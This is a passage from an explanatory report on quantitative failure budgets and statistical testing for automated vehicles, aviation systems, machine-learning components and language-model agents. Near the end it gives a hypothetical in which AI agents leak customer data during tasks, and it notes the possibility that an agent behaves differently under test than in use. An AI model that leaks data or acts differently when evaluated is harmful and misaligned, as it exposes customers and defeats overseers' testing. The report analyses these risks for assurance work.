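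Another approach is to require that a new system be at least as safe as the service it replaces. The French transport administration, DGITM (2022), calculated accident rates as reference levels for automated road transport, with separate figures for buses and coaches. In comments on draft European rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for limits stricter than the current accident rate of the same service or area, and for limits that cover serious injuries as well as deaths.

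The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, give an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for cars, trucks, buses and coaches. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable. Under the regulation, the manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime, even after an authority has accepted the remaining risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended other parts of the rules in March 2026 but did not change the indicative figure.

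The amendment does affect the total harm such a rate permits. It prepares for the approval of automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, whereas the existing scheme caps each type of driverless vehicle at 1,500 registrations a year. If each vehicle drives 2,000 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means 0.3 deaths a year for 1,500 vehicles and 200 for a million.

Aviation uses fixed figures that depend on severity. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the limit for a minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, as 10⁻³ per flight hour. For catastrophic failures the limit is 10⁻⁹, and it too began as a comparison with existing aircraft. Regulators' guidance for large aeroplanes (AMC 25.1309) starts from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributes a tenth of these accidents to failures of aircraft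 systems. It then assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divides the total equally:

$$10^{-6}\times 0.1\div 100=10^{-9}$$

The famous figure is thus the budget for one kind of failure, not for the whole aircraft.

British safety law also requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A carmaker that already meets its limit would still have to install a cheap sensor that prevents many injuries. This principle avoids the main weakness of a fixed limit, which is that manufacturers have no reason to improve a system once it meets the limit. But applying the principle requires deciding how much an avoided injury is worth.

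### A norm for collisions with pedestrians

In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) show how to turn a total budget into limits for particular roads. They use a *quantitative risk norm*, which sets a minimum average time between accidents of each severity. Theirs draws on Swedish data about injured pedestrians and measures severity by impact speed. The car may hit a pedestrian at less than 10 km/h at most once in 100,000 hours on average. The limit becomes ten times stricter with each further 10 km/h, reaching once in 10⁹ hours for impacts above 40 km/h.

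The car can hit a pedestrian only when it meets one. Krook and colleagues assume that this happens once in 1,000 hours on urban roads at 50 km/h, but only once in 10⁷ hours on highways at 100 km/h. The highest permissible probability of an impact per encounter is

$$p_{\max}=\frac{\text{average time between encounters}}{\text{minimum time between impacts}}$$

For impacts above 40 km/h, this gives 10³ ÷ 10⁹, or one in a million, on the urban road and 10⁷ ÷ 10⁹, or one in 100, on the highway. The table applies the formula to four of their road types.

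| Impact speed | Urban, 30 km/h | Urban, 50 km/h | Urban, 70 km/h | Highway, 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between encounters | 100 h | 1,000 h | 10,000 h | 10,000,000 h |
| Below 10 km/h | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | No limit |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | No limit |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | No limit |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
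| Above 40 km/h | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

"No limit" means that the car could hit every pedestrian it meets at that speed and still satisfy the norm. Few people would accept this, but it follows from setting the limit per hour of driving. Each time a car approaches, a stranded motorist on the highway may face 10,000 times the risk of a high-speed impact that a pedestrian on the 50 km/h road faces. A regulator that wants to protect people who are rarely on the road needs to add a limit per encounter.

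The table also depends heavily on the assumed encounter rates. If the car meets a pedestrian every 100 hours on the 50 km/h road instead of every 1,000, all the limits in that column become ten times stricter.

### One limit for every condition, or a shared pool

Krook and colleagues require each type of road to meet the whole norm by itself. If *r_i* is the rate of impacts per hour in condition *i* and *A* is the limit, this rule is

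$$r_i\le A\quad\text{for every } i$$

The alternative is a shared pool, in which only the average has to meet the limit. Each condition counts according to its share *q_i* of driving time:

$$\sum_i q_i r_i\le A$$

The next table compares the rules for impacts above 40 km/h, which the norm limits to one per billion hours. The driving shares and the highway rate in the pool are invented.

| Impacts per billion hours | City | Highway | Average |
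|---|---|---|---|
| Every condition meets the limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared pool, 20% of driving in the city | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The same car, 50% of driving in the city | 4.6 | 0.1 | 2.35 |

Under the pooled budget, good performance on the highway lets the manufacturer sell a car that hits 4.6 times as many people per hour in the city. City pedestrians bear this extra risk, while the manufacturer saves the cost of improving the car's city driving. Pooling is easier to defend when the same people face all the risks. For example, a passenger who rides in the car everywhere might reasonably accept more danger in the city in exchange for less on the highway.

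The pool also depends on the operational profile. In the last row, the car exceeds the limit only because its owners drive more in the city. If every condition meets the limit, any mix of those conditions does too, so the manufacturer doesn't have to predict where people will drive. The stricter rule is therefore more robust, but it is also more expensive to meet.

### Dividing the pool by cost

A manufacturer allowed to pool its failure budget across conditions must still decide how much to give each one. Equal shares are simple but can waste money, because failures are harder to prevent in some conditions than in others. Costs are lowest when an extra dollar spent on any condition would prevent the same amount of harm. If a dollar prevented more harm in one condition than in another, the manufacturer could reduce total harm at no extra cost by moving money to the first.

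Suppose that each tenfold reduction in harm costs *k_i* in condition *i*, however low the rate already is. The cheapest shares of the limit are then proportional to these costs:

$$h_i=A\times\frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

Here *h_i* is the harm that condition *i* may contribute. If a tenfold reduction in harm costs 9 million dollars for night driving and 1 million for day driving, night driving gets 90% of the harm budget and day driving gets 10%. This saves about 1.6 million dollars compared with equal shares, for the same total harm.

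If the failure budget limits only the total across operating conditions, people who walk at night bear most of the risk, only because they are expensive to protect. A regulator can limit this effect by also setting a ceiling that no single condition may exceed.

### Hazards that BMW's example accepts and rejects

Werling and colleagues divide their total among hazardous scenarios instead of types of road. They first calculate how much harm each scenario would cause if the car did not react to it, and then choose among three responses. They warn that they simplified the numbers in their examples.

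| Scenario | How often it occurs | Harm if the car does not react | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead | 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour | Accept the risk |
| A stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | Once in 50 hours | 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour | Require the car to avoid it |
| The car changes lanes when it should not | No figure given | No figure given | Remove automatic lane changes |

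The falling tree uses only 0.4% of the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour, so the engineers can leave it without a countermeasure. But 250 such hazards would use up the whole limit. A manufacturer therefore has to keep a running total of the risks it accepts, and would be wise to reserve some of the budget for hazards it has not yet found.

The blocked lane would cause one death in 500 hours. Werling and colleagues allot it 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate in their example. Since one in ten such collisions is fatal, the car may fail to react in

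$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02\times 0.1}=5\times 10^{-7}$$

of these encounters, or one in 2 million. They consider this unattainable with a single sensor and propose the vote among three sensors described earlier.

These allotments are provisional. If a system handles blocked lanes better than planned but sudden braking worse, engineers can reasonably move part of the budget from blocked lanes to sudden braking. But they should recheck who is exposed with each transfer, because a false stop mainly endangers people in the car behind, who gain little if the car gets better at avoiding obstacles ahead.

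### Narrowing the domain instead of improving the component

If a component cannot meet its failure budget, designers can change the car's task, for example by removing automatic lane changes. In BMW's example car, the failure rate required for automatic lane changes seemed unrealistically low for the sensors the car would have. Werling and colleagues say that changes to the product usually reduce risk more than any other measure.

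Driving more slowly can have a similar effect. In an example that Krook and colleagues take from earlier work, a car travels at 60 km/h on an urban road where it meets a pedestrian every 10,000 hours. With its current braking system, it would hit 5% of those pedestrians at 10 to 20 km/h. That is one such impact every 200,000 hours, five times the rate the norm allows. The manufacturer can improve the system until the car hits only 1% of them at those speeds, or limit the car to a speed at which the existing system meets the norm.

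However, a narrower domain does not always make the target easier to reach. If the limit is based on human drivers' injury rate, it has to reflect their rate in the same conditions. Suppose people cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries an hour overall but only 10⁻⁷ in dry weather. A car restricted to dry weather must then meet a limit that is a third lower. People will also still drive in the rain, and the system's budget does not include the injuries they cause there.

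A narrow operating domain can change the requirement considerably. Under the new European rules for valet parking, cars may drive themselves at no more than 30 km/h in parking areas, and they must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that are in their path or move into it. The rules give no tolerable collision rate, but a manufacturer still needs one for its own planning because no finite number of tests can show that a collision will never happen.

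Engineers can also use test data to find the boundary of the operating domain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses simulated drives of a valet-parking system to learn which combinations of light, fog, rain, sun angle and speed are safe. People should review such boundaries because the learned rules can conflict. One published rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, but another admits speeds above 56.64 km/h under conditions that can occur at the same time, so the same drive could count as both inside and outside the domain.

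### From an operating condition to a component

Once a condition has its budget, engineers divide it among the components that could use it up. Krook and colleagues split the car into three parts that sense, plan and act. They write a specification for each part and propose a mathematical proof that the car never hits a pedestrian if all three meet their specifications. An impact then requires at least one part to violate its specification, so the probability of an impact is at most the sum of the three violation probabilities, whether or not the violations are independent.

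In the example, the three probabilities add up to 1%, the limit for impacts below 10 km/h on the 50 km/h road. For impacts above 40 km/h, they would have to add up to no more than one in a million. Engineers have to design to the stricter limit unless they can show that most violations lead only to slow impacts.

Pai traces a failure budget down to a single image for a system that warns pilots taxiing towards a no-entry sign. Pilots also look out for the signs, so a failed warning counts as minor and its limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

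1. **Allot a share to the component.** The safety analysis allows the sign detector to cause 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. For a flight of four hours, this is a tenth of the system's limit.
2. **Convert to signs.** An aircraft passes two such signs per flight, so the detector may miss each with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai still labels this figure "per flight", but after the division it applies to one sign.
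3. **Convert to images.** The camera takes 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six. If misses are independent, the model may miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

The model can easily meet the strict limit on missed signs, but only if the assumption in the third step holds. Like obstacles that a car's camera misses in every frame, a few signs too dirty to recognise would invalidate the calculation. If one sign in 1,000 were this dirty, the detector would miss five times as many signs as the budget allows, even if it missed no others.

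### Levy and Perl's budget for emergency braking

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to set such limits for AI systems in general. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require acceptable risk without putting a number on it. Under their proposal, an authority would publish the highest acceptable failure probability before the developer tests anything, and a statistical test would then show whether the system meets it. This separates the political decision about how much risk to accept from the engineering, and makes it harder for a developer to choose a limit that its product already satisfies.

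Their example is an emergency braking system with a limit *δ* of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. They divide it among three disturbances to the camera image:

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,P(\text{failure}\mid\varepsilon_i)\le\delta$$

Here *ε_i* is a disturbance and *ω_i* is its exposure weight, or how often the car encounters it. The disturbances are glare, a scratched lens and thermal noise, which is random variation in the image caused by the sensor. Thermal noise is always present, so its weight is 1. Levy and Perl describe the other two weights only as high or low, and give no budget for any of the three disturbances.

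The two sides of the formula have different units. The test measures the share of disturbed images in which the model misses a pedestrian, while the limit is a rate per hour. Levy and Perl compare the two directly, which ignores how many images of pedestrians the camera takes per hour. If each miss counted as a failure, the correct limit would be as follows.

| Images of pedestrians | Limit per image for 10⁻⁹ failures per hour |
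|---|---|
| Ten a second, all the time | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| One pedestrian in 1,000 hours, 50 images of each | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first limit is far stricter than Levy and Perl's figure, and the second is 20 times looser. Neither is realistic, because a car can miss a pedestrian in one image and still brake in time. A usable budget would need Pai's intermediate steps, which go from hours to encounters and then from encounters to images.

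The three disturbances also overlap. Thermal noise is present during glare, and sunlight can fall on a scratched lens. Adding the failure probabilities is safe if the tests for each disturbance also include the others as they occur in practice, because the sum then overstates the risk by counting some failures twice. But if engineers test the disturbances one at a time, they never test the combination. Suppose glare affects 5% of driving and scratches 1%, independently of each other, so that both are present 0.05% of the time. If the model misses one pedestrian image in 1,000 when both are present, the combination alone contributes 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times Levy and Perl's limit. Dividing driving into four conditions (glare only, scratches only, both, and neither), with thermal noise included in each, would solve this problem.

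Finally, the three disturbances take up the entire limit, which leaves nothing for the brakes, the other software or a pedestrian in unusual clothing. In aviation, 10⁻⁹ is the allowance for each catastrophic failure, whereas Levy and Perl use it as a total and apply it to a failure that is not always catastrophic.

### Budgets for language-model uses

Failure budgets for language models can be set per request, which avoids converting from hours. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) argues that two uses of the same model should have different budgets if their failures do different amounts of harm, and proposes four classes.

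| Class | Examples | Weighted failures per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage, legal filings | 1 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service, help with claims | 5 |
| Internal productivity | Document search, summaries | 20 |
| Experimental | Prototypes, research assistants | 100 |

A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity failure as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. Bajaj wants legal, compliance, product and engineering staff to agree on the class before anyone chooses a model. This order is sound for the same reason that Levy and Perl want a public limit set before the test.

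The limits have little support and are best read as one person's suggestions. Bajaj describes the strictest one, 0.1%, as consistent with the Basel rules on model risk in banking, but the reference is to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which is not a Basel document. Bajaj also cites a British review of how financial firms treat consumers, but that does not explain why medical triage should have the same limit. The experimental class gets the loosest limit because its failures are supposed to harm nobody outside the company. The paper does not derive the limits of 5 and 20.

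The severity weights also differ very little. A credit service with 100,000 requests could make 33 critical errors a month and stay within the strictest budget. A critical error counts the same as three medium ones, but it is surely worse if it means that a hospital sends home a patient who needed urgent care.

Bajaj's worked example contains an arithmetic error. The credit service has one critical and one high-severity failure, which add up to 5 weighted failures. Over 100,000 requests, that is 0.05 weighted failures per 1,000, or 5% of the budget. The paper reports 50% and a warning, although even 50% would not trigger a warning under its own thresholds.

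A harder problem is that the calculation counts only failures that someone has noticed. In Bajaj's own survey, monitoring had raised no alert in 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents. A company with poor monitoring will therefore appear to use less of its budget than one that looks carefully. A company can correct for this by having people check a random sample of requests and estimating how many failures it missed.

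A company can also derive its limit from the harm it will accept. Suppose shop A, whose refund tool misjudges 2.7% of claims, handles 1,000 claims a day and accepts a loss of 800 dollars a day. At 80 dollars per error, its limit is ten errors a day, but the tool makes about 27. If staff take over the 200 partial returns, the tool makes about seven errors on the remaining 800 claims, and the shop meets its limit provided the staff make no more than two.

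In this solution, all kinds of claim share one failure budget. The tool misjudges 2% of claims for missing parcels but only 0.25% of those for damaged items. If its errors are unjustified refusals, customers whose parcels never arrived are eight times as likely to lose money they are owed. Requiring an error rate below 1% for every kind of claim would protect them, but staff would then have to handle half of all claims.

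## Testing whether a budget is met

Shop A can find out within a few days whether its refund tool makes more than ten errors a day, because errors are frequent enough to count. A carmaker whose budget allows one serious injury in 10 million hours will probably see no injury in testing, whether or not the car meets the budget. The carmaker has to work out how many hours without an injury are enough evidence that it does.

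### The length of a failure-free test

Under the Poisson model from the first section, a car that fails at a steady rate of *R* per hour has a probability of *e*^(−*Rτ*) of driving *τ* hours without a failure. For a car exactly at the limit *A*, this probability is *e*^(−*Aτ*), and for a worse car it is lower. Let *α* be the highest acceptable chance of passing a car that is too unsafe. Setting *e*^(−*Aτ*) equal to *α* gives the length of the test:

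$$\tau=\frac{-\ln\alpha}{A}$$

Betschinske and colleagues derive this formula, which also appears in ISO 21448, from the Poisson distribution. At *α* = 5%, the numerator is about 3, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires about 30 million hours without a failure, and a limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour requires about 30,000. If 3,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, they take almost three years to reach 30 million hours and one day to reach 30,000.

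A car's failure rate has to be far below the limit for the car to have a good chance of passing. The table shows this for a limit of 10⁻⁷ and for a longer test that permits three failures.

| True failure rate | Passes with no failures in 30 million hours | Passes with at most three failures in 78 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| At the limit | 5% | 5% |
| Half the limit | 22% | 46% |
| A tenth of the limit | 74% | 99% |

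The manufacturer must choose the number of permitted failures before the test starts. Suppose it plans for no failures, sees one, and extends the test to 47 million hours, the correct length for a test that permits one failure. A car at the limit then has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Sequential tests, which evaluate the evidence continuously, let a manufacturer continue after a failure, but Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at *α* = 1%, the best-known sequential test can shorten the minimum distance only if it rejects more than 92% of the systems it should accept.

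A car that passes at *α* = 5% can have much less than a 95% chance of being safe enough. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 systems, 90 of them just above the limit and 10 at a tenth of it. On average, 4.5 of the unsafe systems and 7.4 of the safe ones pass, so more than a third of those that pass are unsafe.

Bayesian statistics does give the probability that a car meets the limit, but that probability depends on what the analyst assumes before the test. If the analyst assumes all failure rates are equally plausible, the test still takes 30 million hours. With Jeffreys' prior, a common choice that gives more weight to rates near zero, it takes 19 million hours. Betschinske and colleagues rightly conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test.

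### Splitting a claim into parts

A car can fail to brake for an obstacle only when there is one, so most hours on the road provide no evidence about this failure. Engineers can instead separately estimate how often obstacles appear and how likely the car is to fail to brake for one, as in the braking example with five camera frames.

Suppose engineers record 80 obstacles in 100,000 hours of ordinary driving. At 97.5% confidence, the true rate is no more than about one obstacle per 1,000 hours. To stay within 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the car may fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. Showing this at 97.5% confidence takes about 36,900 encounters without a failure, which they can stage on a test track rather than wait for on the road.

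The confidence in the combined result is guaranteed to be only 95%. The conclusion follows if both estimates hold, and each has up to a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can therefore be as high as 5%, which happens if they never go wrong together. If the two estimates have error probabilities *α*₁ and *α*₂, the combined confidence is at least

$$1-(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$$

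This holds even if the estimates depend on each other. With 20 parts, each tested at 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence for the whole system drops to zero. Testing each part at 99.75% restores it to 95% and only doubles the length of each test, because the length depends on the logarithm of *α*. These percentages don't account for the possibility that staged encounters are easier than real ones.

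The ISO formula can save even more, because in the earlier example it replaced a limit of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour with one of 10⁻⁴ unjustified stops. But Betschinske and colleagues point out that the formula includes no confidence levels for its three probabilities. The 95% confidence level therefore applies to the rate of unjustified stops, not the rate of injuries.

### Ten ways to reduce road testing

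Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten such approaches. They rated each on whether engineers can calculate the saving, what could make the result invalid, what is still missing before anyone can use it, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals. They call the ratings subjective.

| Approach | How it saves testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Split the limit on harm | Counts hazardous behaviour, which is more frequent than harm | Analysts may overlook dependencies |
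| Split the hazardous behaviour | Tests the trigger and the response separately | Probabilities from an older system may not fit the new one |
| Use redundancy | Tests each channel separately | Channels may share failures |
| Lower the required confidence | Shortens the test directly | More unsafe systems pass |
| Test sequentially | Can continue after a failure | The guarantee lapses if the hypotheses are badly chosen |
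| Use Bayesian statistics | Includes earlier knowledge | No standard way to turn that knowledge into numbers |
| Choose demanding routes | Produces failures sooner | No worked-out correction for the unusual routes |
| Analyse extreme values | Infers rare failures from near misses | Results depend on how one measures a near miss |
| Replay recorded drives | Reuses old data | No published method for adapting data to new sensors |
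| Test selected scenarios | Skips uneventful driving | No agreed measure of sufficient coverage |

The review concludes that every approach has gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none can fully replace field tests. This conclusion does not favour the sponsor, the car supplier Continental, which would benefit from less testing. Some approaches have only small gaps. For example, splitting the limit on harm received the top rating on three criteria and a middling to good one on the fourth, and mainly lacks practical guidance and examples.

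### From a test error to a bound

Tests of machine-learning components usually produce some errors. A model that gets 10 of 1,000 test inputs wrong has a measured error rate of 1%, but its true rate could be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence. Even if the model made no errors on the test, its true rate could be as high as 0.3%. These limits assume that nobody used the test set to choose the model. If developers train 50 versions and keep the one that scores best on the test set, its score is partly due to luck.

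Errors on the training data are an even poorer guide, because training selects a model that fits those data. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose correcting for this with a generalisation bound:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{true}}(h)\le \text{Error}_{\text{emp}}(h)+f(H,D,\delta)$$

*H* is the set of models that training could have produced, *h* is any one of them, *D* is the training data and Error_emp is the measured error. The inequality holds for all models in *H* at once with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. In the simplest textbook version, with *n* training examples and a finite number |*H*| of possible models, the added term is

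$$f=\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With a million training examples, the formula adds 333 percentage points to the measured error, which makes the bound useless. Kaindl and Kramer report that newer bounds for deep networks were still wrong by orders of magnitude in 2020, although ranking models by these bounds gave roughly the right order.

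Kaindl and Kramer would use the bound instead of the measured error in the hazard analysis. If the bound is too high, developers add training data, especially unusual cases and near misses, and try again. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that adding such data may break the assumption that the training data resemble the data seen in use. A fresh test set, used only once, seems more practical for checking a budget, because *H* then contains a single model and the large term in the bound disappears.

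### RoMA and gRoMA

Levy and Perl, who proposed the emergency braking budget discussed earlier, would check it with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates, in four steps, how often small random changes to an input make a classifier fail.

1. **Change the input.** Make about 1,000 copies of an image with random changes up to a maximum size, to imitate disturbances such as a scratched lens.
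2. **Record the scores.** For each copy, note the highest confidence that the model gives to any wrong label.
3. **Check the distribution.** Test whether the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and test again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. **Calculate the probability.** Use the mean and standard deviation to work out how much of the curve lies above a threshold, such as 60% confidence in a wrong label.

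In one example with 10,000 copies, the scores had a mean of 49.9% and a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The 60% threshold is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of random changes cause a failure.

Anyone with 10,000 copies could count 400 failures directly. The curve is useful only for failures too rare to appear in the sample, and in those cases the normality check offers little protection. Suppose one change in 10,000 makes the model respond completely differently. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it, and the other scores may fit a bell curve well enough for RoMA to estimate a failure probability of one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that such a narrow weakness could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

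The normality assumption also fails often. In a standard collection of 10,000 small photos, fewer than 13% gave normally distributed scores without rescaling. With rescaling, RoMA produced a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another.

gRoMA averages RoMA's results over many images of the same category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used 100 images per category and obtained average robustness scores between 99.52% and 99.91%. The tool skips images that the model already gets wrong, so the model's ordinary test error of 6.3% does not affect these scores.

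To bound the error in the average, gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality. For independent values between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed for a margin of *t* is

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

With 100 images and a margin of five percentage points, the inequality allows up to a 61% chance that the true average is below the measured average by more than the margin. The paper reports a chance of less than 0.16% because it replaces the limits of 0 and 1 with five standard deviations on either side of the mean. The inequality requires limits that no value can fall outside, so the smaller figure isn't guaranteed.

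For Levy and Perl's limit of 10⁻⁹, a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer processing a million images a second would need more than 70,000 years. A failure-free test would need 4.6 billion images, also far more than anyone is likely to collect and label. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. They also report no measurements from a braking system.

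The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compares RoMA with an algorithm that calculates the exact share of failing inputs. On six small networks, their results differed by at most one percentage point. But these networks failed on 11% to 95% of inputs, so the comparison does not show whether RoMA can distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻⁴. No comparison was possible for five networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, because the exact algorithm had not finished after 24 hours.

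### Evidence after an update

Each of these tests applies to only one version of a system. According to Kaindl and Kramer, an annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related systems, lets engineers use statistics from past operation only if the software is completely unchanged. Betschinske and colleagues explain that even small changes can alter a system's behaviour considerably. Levy and Perl would require a new test after every "material" update, but they don't define "material".

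Suppose the fleet of 3,000 cars gets new software every three months. The fleet drives about 2.7 million hours on each version. Even if no version fails, the evidence for each one supports only an upper limit of about 10⁻⁶ per hour on its failure rate, which is ten times the budget.

Engineers can save some of the work by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software. This is common in the industry, but changing or moving a camera can make the recordings unusable. A recording also can't show what would have happened if the new software had steered differently.

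The refund tool is easier to retest, because its decision on one claim doesn't change the next claim. The shop can run the old and new versions on the same past claims. If the versions disagree on 0.2% of them, the new version's error rate across all these claims can be at most 0.2 percentage points higher than the old one's, and staff need to review only the disagreements.

### Correcting the estimate after release

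ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and check their risk estimate from release. Suppose a car passed its test of 30,000 hours with no unjustified stops, but customers then report 250 in the first million hours. That is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, two and a half times the limit. A car with this rate would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test, so customers probably drive in conditions that the testers did not.

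The manufacturer can also use the reports to correct the other factors in the formula. If another car was close behind in 50 of the 250 cases, the probability of exposure is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the estimated rate of injury rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, five times the limit. The manufacturer can discover this before anyone is seriously injured.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes figures that allow a similar check. It reports that its cars drove 220.6 million miles in five areas up to March 2026 and had 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94%. This implies about 3 crashes where 50 were expected. With 3 crashes observed, the true average could be as high as 7.75 at 95% confidence, so Waymo's rate is less than a sixth of the human benchmark, if the benchmark is right.

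The figures for a single city can be much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes where about 1.2 were expected, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result, and one 2.5 times as dangerous would still have a 5% chance. Waymo (2025) made no comparison for Atlanta because its cars had driven too few miles there.

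Even Waymo's whole record is too short to test some limits. The company reported more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, or about 13.5 million hours at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour. Even with no deaths, that would be less than half the driving needed to show that the cars meet the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The record also combines several software versions, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

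Crashes with any injury are more common than serious crashes, so counting them can reveal a problem sooner after an update. Waymo's figures imply about 185 crashes with any injury in the 270 million miles, or nearly three a week at its current 4 million miles a week. If an update doubled that rate, the count over four weeks would rise from about 11 to 22, which would rarely happen by chance. Serious crashes, even at double their previous rate, would occur only about once every two months. But if an update increased only serious crashes, the total number of injury crashes would hardly change, and the company could take many months to notice.

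## What benchmark error rates say about deployed AI agents

Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven, so it can calculate a crash rate. A company choosing a model for an AI agent often has much less data. It may know only that model A fails on 20% of a public benchmark's tasks and model B on 10%, and it has to decide from this whether B will do less harm in use.

Combining the factors from the earlier sections gives the expected harm per task:

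$$H=\sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i\,m_i\,s_i$$

For tasks of kind *i*, these are again the share of use *p_i*, the failure rate *λ_i*, the share *m_i* of failures that the safeguards miss, and the average harm *s_i*, here per missed failure. A benchmark reports only an average of the *λ_i*, weighted by its own mix of tasks. The model with the lower benchmark error rate is sure to have the lower *H* if four conditions hold:

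- The tasks in use resemble the benchmark's tasks and have the same mix.
- A missed failure does the same average harm on every kind of task and with either model.
- The safeguards miss the same share of failures on every kind of task and with either model.
- The agent behaves the same way in a test as in use.

The mix of tasks stops mattering if B fails less often than A on every kind of task.

If the conditions don't hold, the better model can do more harm. In a hypothetical example, model A completes half its tasks and leaks customer data in 10% of those, while model B completes 90% and leaks data in 8% of those. B does better on both measures, but it leaks data on 7.2% of all tasks, compared with 5% for A, because it more often reaches the step where a leak is possible.

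### Twelve measures of reliability

An agent with an accuracy of 80% may always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest, or it may succeed 80% of the time on every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University, distinguishes such cases using twelve metrics in four dimensions, which they took from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

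| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | Whether the attempts use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between attempts |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
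| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats or tool names |
| | Prompt | The same ratio after changes to the wording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets a higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
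| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | One minus the average severity of the tasks with a violation |

If an agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth scores 1 for consistency, while an agent that succeeds four times in five on every task scores 0.36. A company can make the first agent much safer by giving the tasks it fails to staff. This doesn't work for the second agent, because it may fail on any task.

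An earlier version of this metric mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task on which the attempts had different outcomes. Four readers noticed the error, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the latest results. The corrected score is somewhat too high with only five attempts per task. An agent with a true 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but random variation would give it an average of 0.2.

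The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier research found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26. Accuracy was clearly higher on those 26 than on the full set, so part of the models' apparent error rate came from errors in the benchmark.

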